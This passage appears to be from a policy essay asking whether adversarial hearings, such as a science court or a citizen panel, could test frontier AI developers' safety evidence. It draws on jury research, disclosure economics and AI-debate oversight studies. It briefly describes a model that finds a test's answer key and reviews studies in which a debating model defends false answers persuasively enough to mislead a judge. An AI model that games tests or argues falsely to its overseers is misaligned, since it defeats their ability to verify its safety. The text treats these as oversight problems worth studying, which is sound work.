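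Robert Banks wrote the Minnesota health department's study of the line. In *Science Court Proposal in Retrospect* (1980), he concluded from the failure that a science court could be useful for narrow regulatory questions on which scientists disagree, but no longer works once the dispute has reached the public. Minnesota is a single case, and an extreme one, because the dispute involved state troopers. Governments seldom consider a special hearing until a dispute has become public, so Banks's advice would exclude many of the cases for which Kantrowitz designed the court.

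### Love Canal and missile defence

Kantrowitz had more success at universities. In 1983, during a term at Berkeley, he brought together Beverly Paigen, a geneticist, and William Havender, a biochemist, who had strongly disagreed over Love Canal, a chemical dump in New York State that had leaked into a residential neighbourhood. They first met several times in private to work out where they agreed and disagreed, then cross-examined each other in public in late February.

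According to Reason, they concentrated on listing the disputed technical questions on which new evidence might change their minds. This is a demanding standard, because an expert who says what evidence would change their mind has made a claim that evidence could prove wrong. Marino and Becker had not done this at first. Kantrowitz decided that future opponents should also list in advance the statements they already agreed on.

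Kantrowitz tried this at Dartmouth College in May 1985 on the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to shoot down Soviet nuclear missiles, partly with weapons in space. Reason reports that four scientists took part. Mandel (1986), in *Star Wars*, describes the session on 24 May between Edward Gerry, who had served on a team that advised Reagan on missile defence, and Richard Garwin, a physicist and prominent critic of the plan. They spent the morning sorting statements into agreed and disputed ones, and were to cross-examine each other in an open session that afternoon. But they agreed on so much that there was "almost nothing to talk about" by then. Kantrowitz was astonished and a little embarrassed.

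Gerry and Garwin agreed on 15 statements. One was that a missile defence could not work if an enemy could place mines in space close enough to destroy the defence's satellites. Another was that countermeasures, the steps an enemy might take to defeat the system, were a fundamental problem for a high-performance defence. Mandel thought these statements were hardly breakthroughs. Still, it was useful for the public to hear one of the plan's own advisers accept the point about countermeasures while television advertisements were presenting missile defence as a shield in a child's drawing.

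A third agreed statement was less useful. It said that the programme was exploring possible solutions to all the countermeasures raised publicly "and more". An outside critic can't easily check what "and more" covers. Kantrowitz later complained that when technical information is secret, "one cannot tell whether politics or science is speaking". A panel would have the same problem if an AI company told it that the company had addressed every known danger and some others that it could not discuss.

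The statements also left out much of what divided the two camps. Jay Lawrence, a Dartmouth physicist who opposed the plan, argued that the Soviet Union could develop countermeasures faster and more cheaply than America could build the defence. Robert Jastrow, a colleague who supported it, thought that even an imperfect defence would make Soviet planners too unsure of success to strike first. These are predictions about how an opponent will behave, not simply value judgements, but no physicist could test them in a laboratory. Much of the argument about dangerous AI models also depends on predicting what criminals or hostile governments would do with them.

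The rules at both universities were informal, and the main restriction was a ban on discussing policy. The audiences included students, professors and members of the public. Kantrowitz, who organised the Dartmouth hearing, was not obviously neutral, because the laboratory he had founded built large lasers that later contributed to the technical basis for the missile defence programme. Neither hearing was part of an official decision, so the participants risked at most some embarrassment and could concede a point much more easily than in a hearing that could cancel a programme.

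The trials still count against the strongest version of the critics' objection. The sociologist Dorothy Nelkin had suggested that people could separate facts from values only when the facts involved "simple measurement and little interpretation", and that such facts were seldom controversial or could be settled by existing means. Power lines, Love Canal and missile defence were all controversial, yet in each case the experts discussed factual claims separately from the policy. The trials don't show that these claims mattered most to the public.

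### The losing side wants the hearing

Looking back in 1993, Mazur noticed that whenever anyone had tried a procedure like the science court, one side wanted to take part and the other had to be prodded. The willing side was always the one losing the policy fight. The winning side apparently thought that a hearing could not improve its position and might damage it.

Mazur based this on a few cases, several of which he or Kantrowitz had organised, and he inferred the motives. But the reasoning is simple enough to apply more widely. If a company already has permission to build, the best result it can get from a hearing is to keep that permission. Its opponents have already lost, so almost any hearing could help them. The company therefore has reason to avoid a hearing even if its evidence is excellent, as long as there is some risk that the hearing will go badly.

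Minnesota fits the pattern only in part. The co-operatives, who were winning, accepted a hearing in principle, so long as it covered only health and construction continued. The farmers, who were losing, rejected those terms. Each side seems to have considered what a particular hearing could do for it. A court that could not stop the line would neither threaten the co-operatives nor help the farmers, and the co-operatives lost interest when the farmers asked for one that would at least delay it.

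Whether a side takes part may also depend on who is judging. Mazur cites advice that a company with a doubtful patent should avoid an expert arbitrator, who will know exactly how weak the patent is, and take its chances with a judge who does not understand the technology. By the same reasoning, a developer with weak safety evidence might prefer a panel of citizens to a panel of scientists, and one with strong but complicated evidence might prefer the scientists.

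### When the reluctant side turns up

The experts who refused to debate Marino in a science court had been willing to testify at New York's permit hearings, where he and Becker appeared for the other side. They were willing because the power companies needed a permit and could not get one without making their case.

The US Department of Energy had similar power over fusion researchers. In the spring of 1977 it had to choose among 11 designs for fusion reactors, and it thought ordinary peer review would take too long. For each design it appointed advocates, who had usually helped to develop it, and critics to look for its weaknesses. A panel, mostly of fusion specialists, scored the designs on their physics, their engineering and how desirable the finished reactor would be. The department planned to pick one or two of the most promising for further testing, so a team that stayed away would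 have given up its chance of support. Kantrowitz told Physics Today that this was the main difference from Minnesota, whose governor "did not have enough power to compel people".

James Decker, who chaired the steering committee, was generally pleased, but said that some of the critics who took part had not fully understood their role or had not taken it seriously. Some also accepted the advocates' position when the evidence was convincing. Decker approved of this because it showed them behaving like scientists rather than lawyers. It would be less desirable before a citizen panel that relied on the critic to keep challenging the advocates. The fusion critics also belonged to the same small field as the people they criticised, and nobody outside it was angry about the outcome.

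Courts routinely use conditions of this kind. Field notes that they increasingly require parties to try mediation or arbitration before a trial. He also observes that people often see the weakness of their own case only after fully preparing for a confrontation. If so, preparing for a hearing can be useful even if the hearing never takes place, as long as both sides expect it to.

A voluntary hearing is therefore likely to fail when the side that holds the evidence is also ahead, unless taking part is a condition of something that side still wants. Frontier AI developers are usually in this position. They hold most of the evidence about their models, and where no law requires permission to release one, they are ahead by default. They might still want something from a government, such as a licence, a public contract or protection from some lawsuits, and the government could make any of these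 depend on appearing before the panel. The condition would need limits, such as a fixed timetable, because opponents who expected to lose could demand one hearing after another to cause delay.

The order of events matters just as much. Minnesota issued the power line's certificate of need in April 1976 and its construction permit that June. When Perpich proposed a science court nine months later, the co-operatives already had the state approvals they needed. A government would be in much the same position if it let a company release a model and only then invited it to defend the safety evidence.

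## Can lay people judge between opposing experts?

Even if a developer and its critics both agreed to appear, a citizen panel would have to work out which side had the better evidence. Most research on whether lay people can do this uses mock juries, whose members read, hear or watch an invented trial and then give a verdict. Because the researchers write the evidence, they can have an expert present a sound study to some participants and the same study with a flaw to others. If both groups trust the expert equally, the second group has missed the flaw. Real trials don't allow this comparison because each jury hears only one version of the evidence.

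In the United States, much of this work tests a claim the Supreme Court made in 1993 in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*. The court told judges to keep unreliable science out of trials, and it expected cross-examination and opposing evidence to protect the jury from any that got in. Psychologists have since asked whether jurors notice a flawed study unaided, and whether cross-examination or an opposing expert helps them notice.

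### Flaws that people notice and flaws they miss

For *I Spy with My Little Eye* (2010), McAuliff and Duckworth had 223 people eligible for jury service read about a child sexual abuse case in which an expert for the defence described his own study of memory and suggestibility. The study was sound in one version of the case. In each of the others it had one flaw: no control group, a confound (a second difference between the groups that could explain the result), or a researcher whose expectations could have influenced the findings. Participants rated the sound study above the one without a control group, but no higher than the other two.

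Confounds are easy to miss in AI testing too. If a company gives its new model better tools than it gave the old one, a higher score may come from the tools.

People don't reliably notice even a missing control group. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, the psychologist Margaret Bull Kovera looks back on thirty years of this research and lists this among the flaws that jurors failed to notice in several experiments. Judges and lawyers did little better. When Kovera and McAuliff showed judges a sexual harassment case, the judges were as likely to admit the expert's study when it was flawed as when it was sound. Lawyers were as likely to question the validity of the sound study as of the flawed ones, and 95 per cent said they would ask the judge to exclude the evidence.

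Training in research seems to help. Kovera cites earlier work in which advanced psychology students were much better than advanced law students at evaluating statistical claims and research methods. This supports Kantrowitz's preference for scientist judges, though it doesn't show how well scientists would judge outside their own subject.

Scientists now also look for newer signs of quality. *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements* (Wiechert, de Groot and colleagues, 2026) tested whether lay people do the same. Participants had to study a glossary and pass a test on it before reading invented criminal cases in which memory research cast doubt on the evidence against a suspect. They rated their confidence in the research from 0 to 100. About 90 people without doctorates completed each of the two experiments.

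Lay participants' average confidence was 68 when a study had about 1,000 participants and 53 when it had about ten. In the second experiment, the figures were 65 and 54. Preregistration, which means that researchers publish their plan before they collect data, made no difference, with averages of 60.45 with it and 60.44 without. Lay participants also did not put more trust in replications or in meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, though people with doctorates did. None of these features clearly changed how guilty anyone thought the suspect was.

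That last finding is less worrying than it looks, because a large study can show that suggestive questions distort memory without showing that they distorted a particular witness's memory. A juror could therefore trust the research and remain unsure about the suspect. The confidence ratings matter more for a panel on AI. They suggest that a test with 10,000 questions would impress panellists, who might not ask whether the answers were in the model's training data.

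### When cross-examination helps

Cross-examination by a lawyer who understands the science can sometimes help jurors spot flaws in scientific evidence. Kovera reports that it helped mock jurors recognise a missing control group, but not a measure that failed to capture what the researcher intended or a psychological test that gave inconsistent results.

Austin (2013), in *Evaluating the Influence of Daubert's Cross-Examination Safeguard on Attorneys' and Jurors' Judgments*, tested whether scientifically informed cross-examination helps jurors judge expert evidence. In the experiment, 192 mock jurors watched a filmed civil trial in which a psychologist testified about a student's intelligence test. Some saw an examiner who knew enough science to ask about the test's weaknesses. According to Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors*, which summarises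 the version that Austin Chorn and Kovera published in 2019, one version of the trial had the psychologist admit that her expectations might have biased the results, because she had tested only children whom school officials thought might need remedial classes. Jurors who heard informed questions were no better at judging the test's quality than those who heard uninformed ones. It made no difference whether a lawyer or the judge asked the questions, which is discouraging for proposals that rely on neutral questioning.

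A more encouraging result comes from Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017), in *Individual versus group decision making*. They played a recorded trial to 192 students in 32 six-person juries. A worker claimed that industrial chemicals called PCBs had given him colon cancer. One side's expert had found a link between PCBs and cancer in rats, and the other side's expert had found none. One study was much weaker because it had no control group, exposed the rats to PCBs in an unrealistic way and had not passed peer review. The researchers varied which side had the weak study, so jurors could not get the right answer just by sympathising with the worker.

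Every jury heard lawyers attack both experts over their credentials, their fees and how often they testified for the same side. Half the juries also heard a lawyer expose the flaws in the weak study. Jurors rated each expert's credibility from 1 to 6 before and after discussing the case:

| What the lawyer attacked | Stronger expert, before and after | Weaker expert, before and after |
|---|---|---|
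| Credentials, fees and the weak study's flaws | 4.52, then 5.07 | 4.45, then 3.52 |
| Credentials and fees only | 4.64, then 4.76 | 4.88, then 4.36 |

Once the lawyer had exposed the flaws, discussion raised trust in the better expert and lowered it in the worse one, as a hearing should. The effect on verdicts is less clear. The researchers combined each juror's verdict and confidence into a 22-point accuracy scale and, using a statistical model, estimated that the better questioning raised scores by about four points. But the raw averages differed by only one point, both before discussion (16.3 against 15.3) and after it (17.5 against 16.5). Only 13 of the 32 juries agreed on the verdict that matched the stronger study. The others either agreed on the wrong verdict or were still divided after half an hour.

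The discussions were mostly sensible, and four in five comments about the experts dealt with the substance of their evidence. But in juries that had heard about the flaws, jurors who favoured the better study persuaded more people when they also mentioned things like credentials and fees. The researchers had deliberately matched the two experts on these points, so some juries reached the right verdict partly through irrelevant arguments.

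This result may differ from Austin's partly because the weak study in the PCB trial had several flaws, including the one people find easiest to understand, a missing control group. The students could also compare the weak study with a better one on the same question.

### Discrimination or general distrust

An opposing expert is useful if jurors come to trust a bad study less while continuing to trust a good one. Lora Levett and Kovera did not find this effect in their 2008 experiment, which Austin describes in detail. Mock jurors read a transcript of a child abuse trial in which the defence expert's study, depending on the version, was sound, lacked a control group or had a confound. Some read no opposing testimony, while others read testimony from a prosecution expert who either criticised the study's methods or ignored them.

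Jurors who read an opposing expert's testimony returned more guilty verdicts, whether or not the defence expert's study was sound and whether or not the opposing expert had discussed its methods. The disagreement itself seems to have made jurors doubt both experts.

A second experiment, published in 2009, found a small improvement. The case was about sexual harassment, and the flawed study lacked a control group. When the opposing expert discussed the study's methods, jurors rated the sound study as more valid than the flawed one and the expert who presented it as more competent. But this did not affect their verdicts.

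Research on eyewitnesses suggests that a second expert can undo the effect of the first. In an experiment by Brian Cutler and Steven Penrod, a single expert made jurors pay more attention to whether a witness had seen the crime under good or bad conditions. Adding an opposing expert made jurors less sensitive to those conditions and more doubtful about the identification in general. In a later study by Jennifer Devenport and Cutler, participants who heard opposing experts also thought less of psychology as a science.

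Some results are weaker evidence for opposing experts than they appear. In one experiment, 155 mock jurors heard invalid hair-comparison testimony in a sexual assault case. They returned more not-guilty verdicts when a defence expert explained the limits of the method, while instructions from the judge had no effect. The jurors may well have understood the criticism. But every version of the trial contained bad science, so the experiment doesn't show whether a defence expert would have discredited good science just as much.

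The Association for Psychological Science article reports one clear exception, in which an opposing expert helped jurors tell good evidence from bad. The expert used a visual demonstration that took them step by step through the study's flaws and showed why each undermined the conclusion. This is only one experiment, but the method is easy to copy. A challenger could show a panel a test question, the answer that the company's software had marked as correct, and why that answer should not have counted.

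A challenger who produced only general distrust would help whichever side wins by default, and with frontier models that is usually the developer.

### Experts who know who hired them

Jurors have some reason to distrust both experts. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same sex offenders from their case files. The researchers led some of them to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. A lawyer met each expert briefly to make the story convincing.

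Experts who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to give the offenders higher risk scores. The two groups' scores for the same file differed by as much as 0.85 standard deviations, a large gap. The bias varied from case to case and was stronger on a checklist of psychopathic traits, which requires personal judgement, than on a scale based mainly on facts such as age and previous convictions.

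The experts were assigned to sides at random, so the lawyers had not picked experts who already agreed with them. In a real case lawyers can also do that, which would probably widen the gap. The averages don't show that every expert was swayed, and many of the scores overlapped.

The same pressure would affect a developer's staff and a challenger paid to attack the developer's claims. It would probably be weakest where the evidence is a count, such as how often a model completed a task, and strongest where an expert must judge whether a model "seriously" tried to deceive its user. An organiser could reduce it by asking outside experts to score such material before they learn which side will call them.

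### What jurors ask when they may

Citizen panellists can ask questions, which mock jurors usually cannot do. The best evidence on how ordinary people use this opportunity comes from real trials in Arizona, where jurors may submit written questions for witnesses. *Juror Questions During Trial* (Diamond, Rose and colleagues, 2006) is based on film of 50 civil trials there, including the juries' private deliberations. About half the trials concerned traffic accidents. Jurors submitted 829 questions, and judges allowed witnesses to answer 76 per cent of them.

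Few of the questions suggested that jurors were acting like lawyers for one side, which is what opponents of juror questions fear. Sixty-nine questions (8.3 per cent) seemed designed to prove a point, and one juror probably wrote eight of them. Far more (42 per cent) were what the researchers call cross-checking, which means comparing a witness's claim with another source, a professional standard or an objective measurement. For instance, jurors asked whether a scan had shown the injury that a doctor said she could feel.

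Jurors also engaged with the experts' reasoning. Only 15 of their 257 questions to expert witnesses were about credentials or experience. One juror asked an engineer how he could be sure that an accident victim had hit his shoulder without knowing the victim's weight or how he had been sitting. In a malpractice case, a juror asked how soon paralysis would appear after nerve damage, and the defence expert answered that it would be immediate. The jurors returned to this point three times in their deliberations and concluded that the doctor's treatment had not caused the paralysis.

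The juror's question offered a way to test the two sides' explanations against the dates, but the jury still had to trust the defence's own expert for the answer. An opponent who knew the medical literature could have challenged that answer.

Nobody can say how often the questions led to better verdicts, because the right verdict in a real trial is usually unknown. In a national field experiment, jurors who could ask questions felt better informed, but the researchers concluded that questions did "not clearly help get to the truth", as Smith points out in *Jurors Asking Questions* (Herndon and Smith, 2016), a debate between two American judges. The Arizona sample also leaves out many cases, because lawyers and litigants agreed to filming in only 22 per cent of eligible trials.

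Diamond and colleagues found that jurors' questions added little time to a trial, an average of 33.6 minutes, or a minute and a half per hour. Questions can add more time in long and famous cases. Smith notes that jurors asked Jodi Arias more than 150 questions at her murder trial in Arizona.

People who are free to ask questions therefore seem to look for independent evidence without prompting. They are less likely to ask about a flaw they have never heard of, such as a confound. A challenger could point out such a flaw to a panel, and the panellists' questions could show whether they understood it.

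### The Rootclaim debate

Mock juries hear an expert for minutes, which may be too little time to understand a technical dispute. The deciders in one recent debate had many hours. Rootclaim, a project founded by the Israeli entrepreneur Saar Wilf, uses probability calculations to assess disputed events. It had concluded that the virus behind COVID-19 most likely escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, and offered to bet $100,000 on the outcome of a debate. Peter Miller, who had studied the question as an amateur, accepted and argued that the virus had passed from animals to people at the city's Huanan seafood market.

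The two sides agreed on two judges. Will van Treuren had a doctorate and a background in microbiology and immunology, and Eric Stansifer was an applied mathematician who had worked on viruses. They were more like the judges the science court's designers wanted, scientists from neighbouring fields, than like a citizens' jury. The debate lasted about 15 hours over three sessions, on the market, the virus's genetics and the overall probabilities. The biotechnology entrepreneur Yuri Deigin joined Wilf's side for the genetics session. In early 2024 both judges decided for Miller and published written reasons.

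Much of the argument was about the market, where doctors had found many of the first known patients. Miller argued that this would be an extraordinary coincidence if the virus had come from a laboratory elsewhere in the city. Wilf replied that a crowded market is a natural place for any virus to spread and for doctors to notice it, so the coincidence was much smaller than it looked. Both accepted that the cluster existed, but they disagreed about how surprising it would be under the laboratory theory, and no document could resolve that disagreement.

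Rootclaim paid but rejected the verdict. It argued that a live debate favors whoever recalls details fastest, and that the judges had mishandled probabilities. The complaint about speed has some merit, because Miller knew the early cases in remarkable detail and an opponent who can't check a claim on the spot may have to let it pass. But the format gave Wilf weeks between sessions to prepare a reply.

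The complaint about probabilities also applies to Rootclaim's method, which starts with the odds of each theory and multiplies them by a number for every piece of evidence. A few debatable numbers can therefore decide the result. In a March 2024 account of the debate, the blogger Scott Alexander compared calculations by several people, including the debaters and the judges. Their final odds differed by more than twenty orders of magnitude.

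The debate shows that opponents with money at stake will prepare thoroughly and answer each other point by point, and that two trained judges can reach the same conclusion and explain it. It also shows that a verdict may do little to persuade the loser. Wilf had helped to choose the procedure and still thought afterwards that it had failed. The debate can't show whether such hearings find the truth, because nobody has conclusively established where the virus came from.

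### AI models that debate before a weaker judge

Researchers can score a debate if they already know the right answer, and AI models make it easy to run thousands of debates. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue against each other while a person judges, as a way to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors. The proposal depends on the hope that lies are harder to defend than to expose.

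For a citizen panel, the most important comparison is between two opposed advisers, which researchers call debate, and one adviser who may be wrong, which they call consultancy. Salman Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested both on people judging factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change, some with mainstream beliefs about the subject and others sceptical. Debate made judges 4 to 10 per cent more accurate than consultancy did, depending on the subject. It helped those with mainstream beliefs most, but sceptics who had started out wrong also moved towards the correct answer.

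Other results from the same year are less favourable. Gabriel Recchia and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told participants that an AI system was right most of the time but not always, and tried simple ways to help them catch its mistakes. None helped overall, although arguments for both answers did help when the system was wrong. In a second study, participants became more confident in the system's answers after doing their own research online, even when those answers were wrong.

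A panel on frontier AI could realistically face this difficulty. If nine in ten of a company's safety claims are right, a challenger who attacks all of them may help panellists reject the wrong ones, but may also talk them out of some of the right ones. Whether the hearing is worthwhile then depends on how much worse it is to approve a dangerous model than to delay a safe one, which the accuracy figures don't measure.

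A debate can also fail because the false side is more persuasive. In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2025), Mahak Agarwal and Divyam Khanna had one model give a true answer to a general-knowledge question while another defended a false one. The model judging them often chose the false answer, sometimes with high confidence. Each side spoke only once, so the truthful model had no chance to reply, and neither side had a source the judge could check.

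The debaters' own confidence is no guide to who is right either. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Pradyumna Prasad and Minh Nhat Nguyen (2025) ran 60 debates between models and asked each model to estimate its chance of winning. The average estimate rose from 73 per cent at the start to 83 per cent by the last round, though the two sides' actual chances could not add up to more than 100 per cent.

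### A text that both sides can quote

In the best-known successes, the debaters shared a text. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used questions about stories that the debaters had read and the judges had not. Each debater argued for a different answer and could quote the story, and a program marked the quotations that matched the text exactly. Human judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without any help. For AI judges, the figures were 76 and 48 per cent.

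The checked quotations let a judge rely on what a debater quotes without having to trust the debater. Suppose the question is whether a character in the story knew about a theft. One debater quotes a line in which she denies it, and a mark shows the judge that the line is in the story. The other debater can quote the next paragraph, in which she hides the stolen watch. The judge can then decide which reading fits both passages without deciding which debater is more trustworthy. A debater who invents a quotation gains nothing, since it will lack the mark, and one who quotes selectively risks having the opponent supply the rest.

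Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, found that this advantage did not extend to every kind of problem. Debate beat consultancy across their tasks when the single adviser was randomly assigned an answer to defend. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate clearly helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. The results were mixed on tasks such as mathematics and logic, where everyone saw the same problem, so debate may not help a judge who can't follow a proof.

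A shared text isn't enough by itself. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Alicia Parrish and colleagues (2022) tested people on similar reading questions and found that short debates didn't help them. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) let human debaters argue at greater length about stories that the judges could not read. Judges were right 84 per cent of the time after a debate and 74 per cent after hearing a single consultant. Debate seems to help more when the debaters have time to answer each other and the judge really lacks the information.

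A hearing on a frontier model could copy part of this arrangement. If both sides had the full transcripts of a safety test, a challenger could answer a company's summary by quoting a run in which the model found the answer key, and a clerk could confirm the quotation. But the stories in these experiments contained the answer, and both debaters had read them in full. A challenger who has only the published system card cannot quote anything the company left out.

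## Does an opponent bring out evidence that one side holds?

A challenger who starts with only the system card might still find the missing results or pressure the company into publishing them. Economists have studied both possibilities in mathematical models and laboratory experiments, and the outcome depends mostly on what the challenger can find out. Most of the models assume that a party can withhold facts but can't fabricate them.

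### When silence gives a company away

Sometimes a company will publish bad results even without an opponent. Suppose a product has undergone three safety tests, and everybody knows that the company has the results and could prove them. The panel cares only about how many tests the product passed, and at first considers zero, one, two and three passes equally likely.

If the panel assumed that a silent company had an average product, with 1.5 passes, any company with two or three passes would do better to publish. Only companies with one pass or none would stay silent. A panel that realised this would lower its estimate for silent companies to 0.5, and then a company with one pass would gain by publishing too. That leaves only companies with no passes with nothing to gain by publishing, so the panel can infer that a silent company has none. Economists call this unravelling.

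Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, analysed a decision maker who reasons this way and assumes the worst about anything a party leaves out. This sceptic has to know what the party wants and which facts it could prove. Fluet and Lanzi (2026), in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, cite earlier work showing that a party can again conceal information when nobody can tell whether the party has it. If many companies never run a certain test, a company that ran it and got a bad result can pass for one of them.

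People are also less sceptical than the theory requires. In the laboratory experiments reported in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015), receivers did not think badly enough of senders who withheld information, so some senders kept withholding it. Similarly, most restaurants don't post their hygiene grades unless the law makes them. When the researchers told participants after each round what the senders had hidden, behaviour moved slowly towards full disclosure. A citizen panel usually decides only one case, so it would get no such practice. Discussion may not make up for this, because in another experiment receivers who could consult each other guessed no better about what senders had hidden.

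Benndorf, Kübler and Normann did find almost full disclosure in a version of their experiment where disclosing cost little and participants effectively decided one after another. Several AI developers answering the same list of questions in turn would be closer to that setting than one company facing one panel.

### When a rival does the doubting

Milgrom and Roberts also considered an unsceptical decision maker, who takes whatever the parties show at face value. *Nothing But the Truth?* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2008) summarises their result that even this person will make a fully informed decision if the competing parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

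Suppose a fully informed panel would choose d\*, but the actual panel is leaning towards another decision, d. If at least one party prefers d\* to d and can prove the fact that would change the panel's mind, that party will speak up. If this holds for every wrong decision d, the panel will not settle on one. In the house example, the seller's surveyor may not mention the damp cellar, but the couple's surveyor will, provided the seller let them into the cellar.

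In *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian*, Froeb and Kobayashi (1996) model a flawed jury that brings prior beliefs into the courtroom and treats the evidence as a random sample, although each side has picked what to show. If both sides choose to produce evidence, the jury still reaches the decision it would make with full information.

Two selective accounts can add up to an accurate one. Suppose a device works in 80 per cent of trials. The maker and a critic each pay for 100 trials and report only the results that help them, so the maker shows the jury 80 successes and the critic shows it 20 failures. A jury that naively pools these results sees 80 successes in 100 trials and gets the right answer. But if the maker can afford 400 trials and the critic still only 100, the jury sees 320 successes and 20 failures, and thinks the device works 94 per cent of the time. If the critic has no device to test,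 the jury sees only successes.

The cancelling also depends on the parties supplying evidence rather than interpretations of it. Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz (2016), in *Adversarial Decision Making*, studied opponents who offer rival interpretations of the same evidence. An interpretation further from the most likely one has a lower chance of winning but brings a larger payoff if it does. They found that the resulting decisions were biased. METR's conflicting time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol are rival interpretations of this kind.

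### Two advocates or one investigator

Two arguments from economics favour opposing advocates over the obvious alternative, a neutral investigator with the right to see everything each side holds. One is based on what can be inferred from a side's silence, and the other on what motivates people to search for evidence.

Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, compared two opposing parties with an arbitrator who investigates alone and is, on average, as well informed as they are. The adversarial procedure was still strictly better, because the arbitrator can decide which side must prove its case.

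A much simplified version shows why. A product is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. If it is safe, the company can prove this with probability s. If it is dangerous, the critic can prove that with probability c. When neither proves anything, the chance that the product is dangerous is

(1 − c) / [(1 − c) + (1 − s)].

With s = 0.9 and c = 0.1, that is 90 per cent. If the product were safe, the company would almost certainly have proof, so if it offers none, the panel should reject the product. The panel is then wrong only when the product is safe but the company lacks proof, which happens 5 per cent of the time. An investigator whose chance of finding the answer is 0.5, the average of the two probabilities, would have to guess half the time and would be wrong in 25 per cent of cases.

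The 5 per cent error rate does not depend on the critic. With c = 0, the panel should still reject an unproved product, and it is still wrong 5 per cent of the time. The rate results entirely from putting the burden of proof on the better-informed side. In a 1997 version of the paper, Shin noted increasing returns to improving an interested party's information, but no similar effect for the arbitrator's information.

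The rule is much less attractive if even an honest company finds it hard to prove safety. With s = 0.3, the panel would be wrong 35 per cent of the time, always by rejecting something safe. No test can prove a frontier AI system safe for every use, so the burden of proof can't be relied on as much there as in the model.

Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, study the effort people put into looking for evidence. Suppose a regulator may approve a product, ban it or leave it under its present restrictions. Searching for evidence for approval costs K and succeeds with probability x, and the same is true of searching for evidence for a ban. Either piece of evidence alone justifies a change, but if both turn up they cancel out and the restrictions stay. The regulator can't observe how hard anyone looked, so it can base pay only on the decision.

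If two advocates search for evidence, each can earn w when the decision goes their way. An advocate wins by finding evidence when the opponent finds none, which happens with probability x(1 − x). Searching is worthwhile if x(1 − x)w is at least K, the cost of each advocate's search. The regulator can set w so that each advocate's expected pay just covers this cost, for a total of 2K.

A single investigator who earns a bonus b for any change has a reason to search only one side. Searching one side brings a change with probability x, and searching both brings one with probability 2x(1 − x), because discoveries on both sides cancel out. The second search is worth making only if x(1 − 2x)b ≥ K. With x = 0.4 and K = 1, the bonus must be at least 12.5, and the regulator expects to pay at least 6 instead of 2. If x is 0.5 or more, no bonus is large enough. A bonus for leaving the restrictions in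 place would be worse, since the investigator could earn it by doing nothing.

*Partisan Advocates*, a later article in the Bulletin of Economic Research, extends this argument to contracts that pay for the information itself and concludes that partisans still cost less to hire than impartial agents. The theory favours partisans less clearly on accuracy. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, modelled both a court that compares each side's most favourable piece of evidence and an investigator who averages all the evidence found. Neither was more accurate in all circumstances.

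Each argument rests on conditions that a company with sole possession of the evidence may break:

| Argument for disclosure or accuracy | What it needs | If only the company has the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A sceptical panel forces disclosure | The panel knows what the company could show and assumes the worst about gaps | The panel may not know that a test exists |
| Opponents inform a trusting panel | For any wrong decision, somebody who gains from correcting it can prove the decisive fact | No outsider can prove it |
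| A naive jury gets the right answer | Both sides produce evidence | The jury sees only the favourable part |
| The burden of proof makes silence informative | The panel knows which side is better informed, and safe products can usually be proved safe | The rule still works, but rejects safe products that lack proof |
| Paid advocates search harder | Each has a real chance of finding something | No fee makes the critic's search succeed |

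All five also assume that nobody distorts the evidence. Emons and Fluet's *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony* lets the parties distort it at a cost. In their model, the two sides never testify together. When the evidence strongly favours one side, that side testifies and exaggerates. When the evidence is close to what the arbiter already expected, neither side testifies.

### What happened when the wrong party held the secret

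Block, Parker and colleagues (2000), in *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial Versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes*, directly tested the condition about access. Participants argued over a sum of money in disputes that one party, "Mr. Right", ought to win against the other, "Mr. Wrong". The referee who decided each dispute was passive in the adversarial version and controlled the questioning in the inquisitorial one.

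The researchers also varied who knew the fact that discredited Mr. Wrong's case. The inquisitorial procedure revealed more and produced more accurate decisions when only Mr. Wrong knew it, but the adversarial procedure did better on both measures when Mr. Right had a clue about it.

Mr. Right needed only a clue, so a challenger who knew the titles and dates of a developer's tests, without knowing the results, might know enough to ask the right question. But a hearing based on a published system card most resembles the first condition, in which only one side knows what there is to hide.

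In *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, Block and Parker (2000) found that when the hidden fact stayed hidden, deciders did not draw the inference from silence that Shin's theory predicts. Those in the adversarial version were more inclined to split the money equally, and their decisions were less accurate than those in the inquisitorial version. A panel that heard nothing decisive might similarly choose a halfway measure, such as a limited release, because it felt fair rather than because the evidence supported it.

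Opponents who all have access to the evidence behave differently. In *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973) asked 104 first-year law students to investigate a tavern stabbing by buying facts, each costing more than the last. Some students stood to gain if their client won, and the others were told to help the judge reach a fair decision.

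The partisans searched harder only when the facts were going against them. If just a quarter of the facts favoured their side, they bought about 26 on average, compared with about 20 for the neutral students. This changed the balance of evidence the judge would see. When the evidence was split 25–75, two partisans passed on a split of about 36–64, while two neutral students passed on 25–75. The total number of different facts was similar in every arrangement, at 18 to 20.

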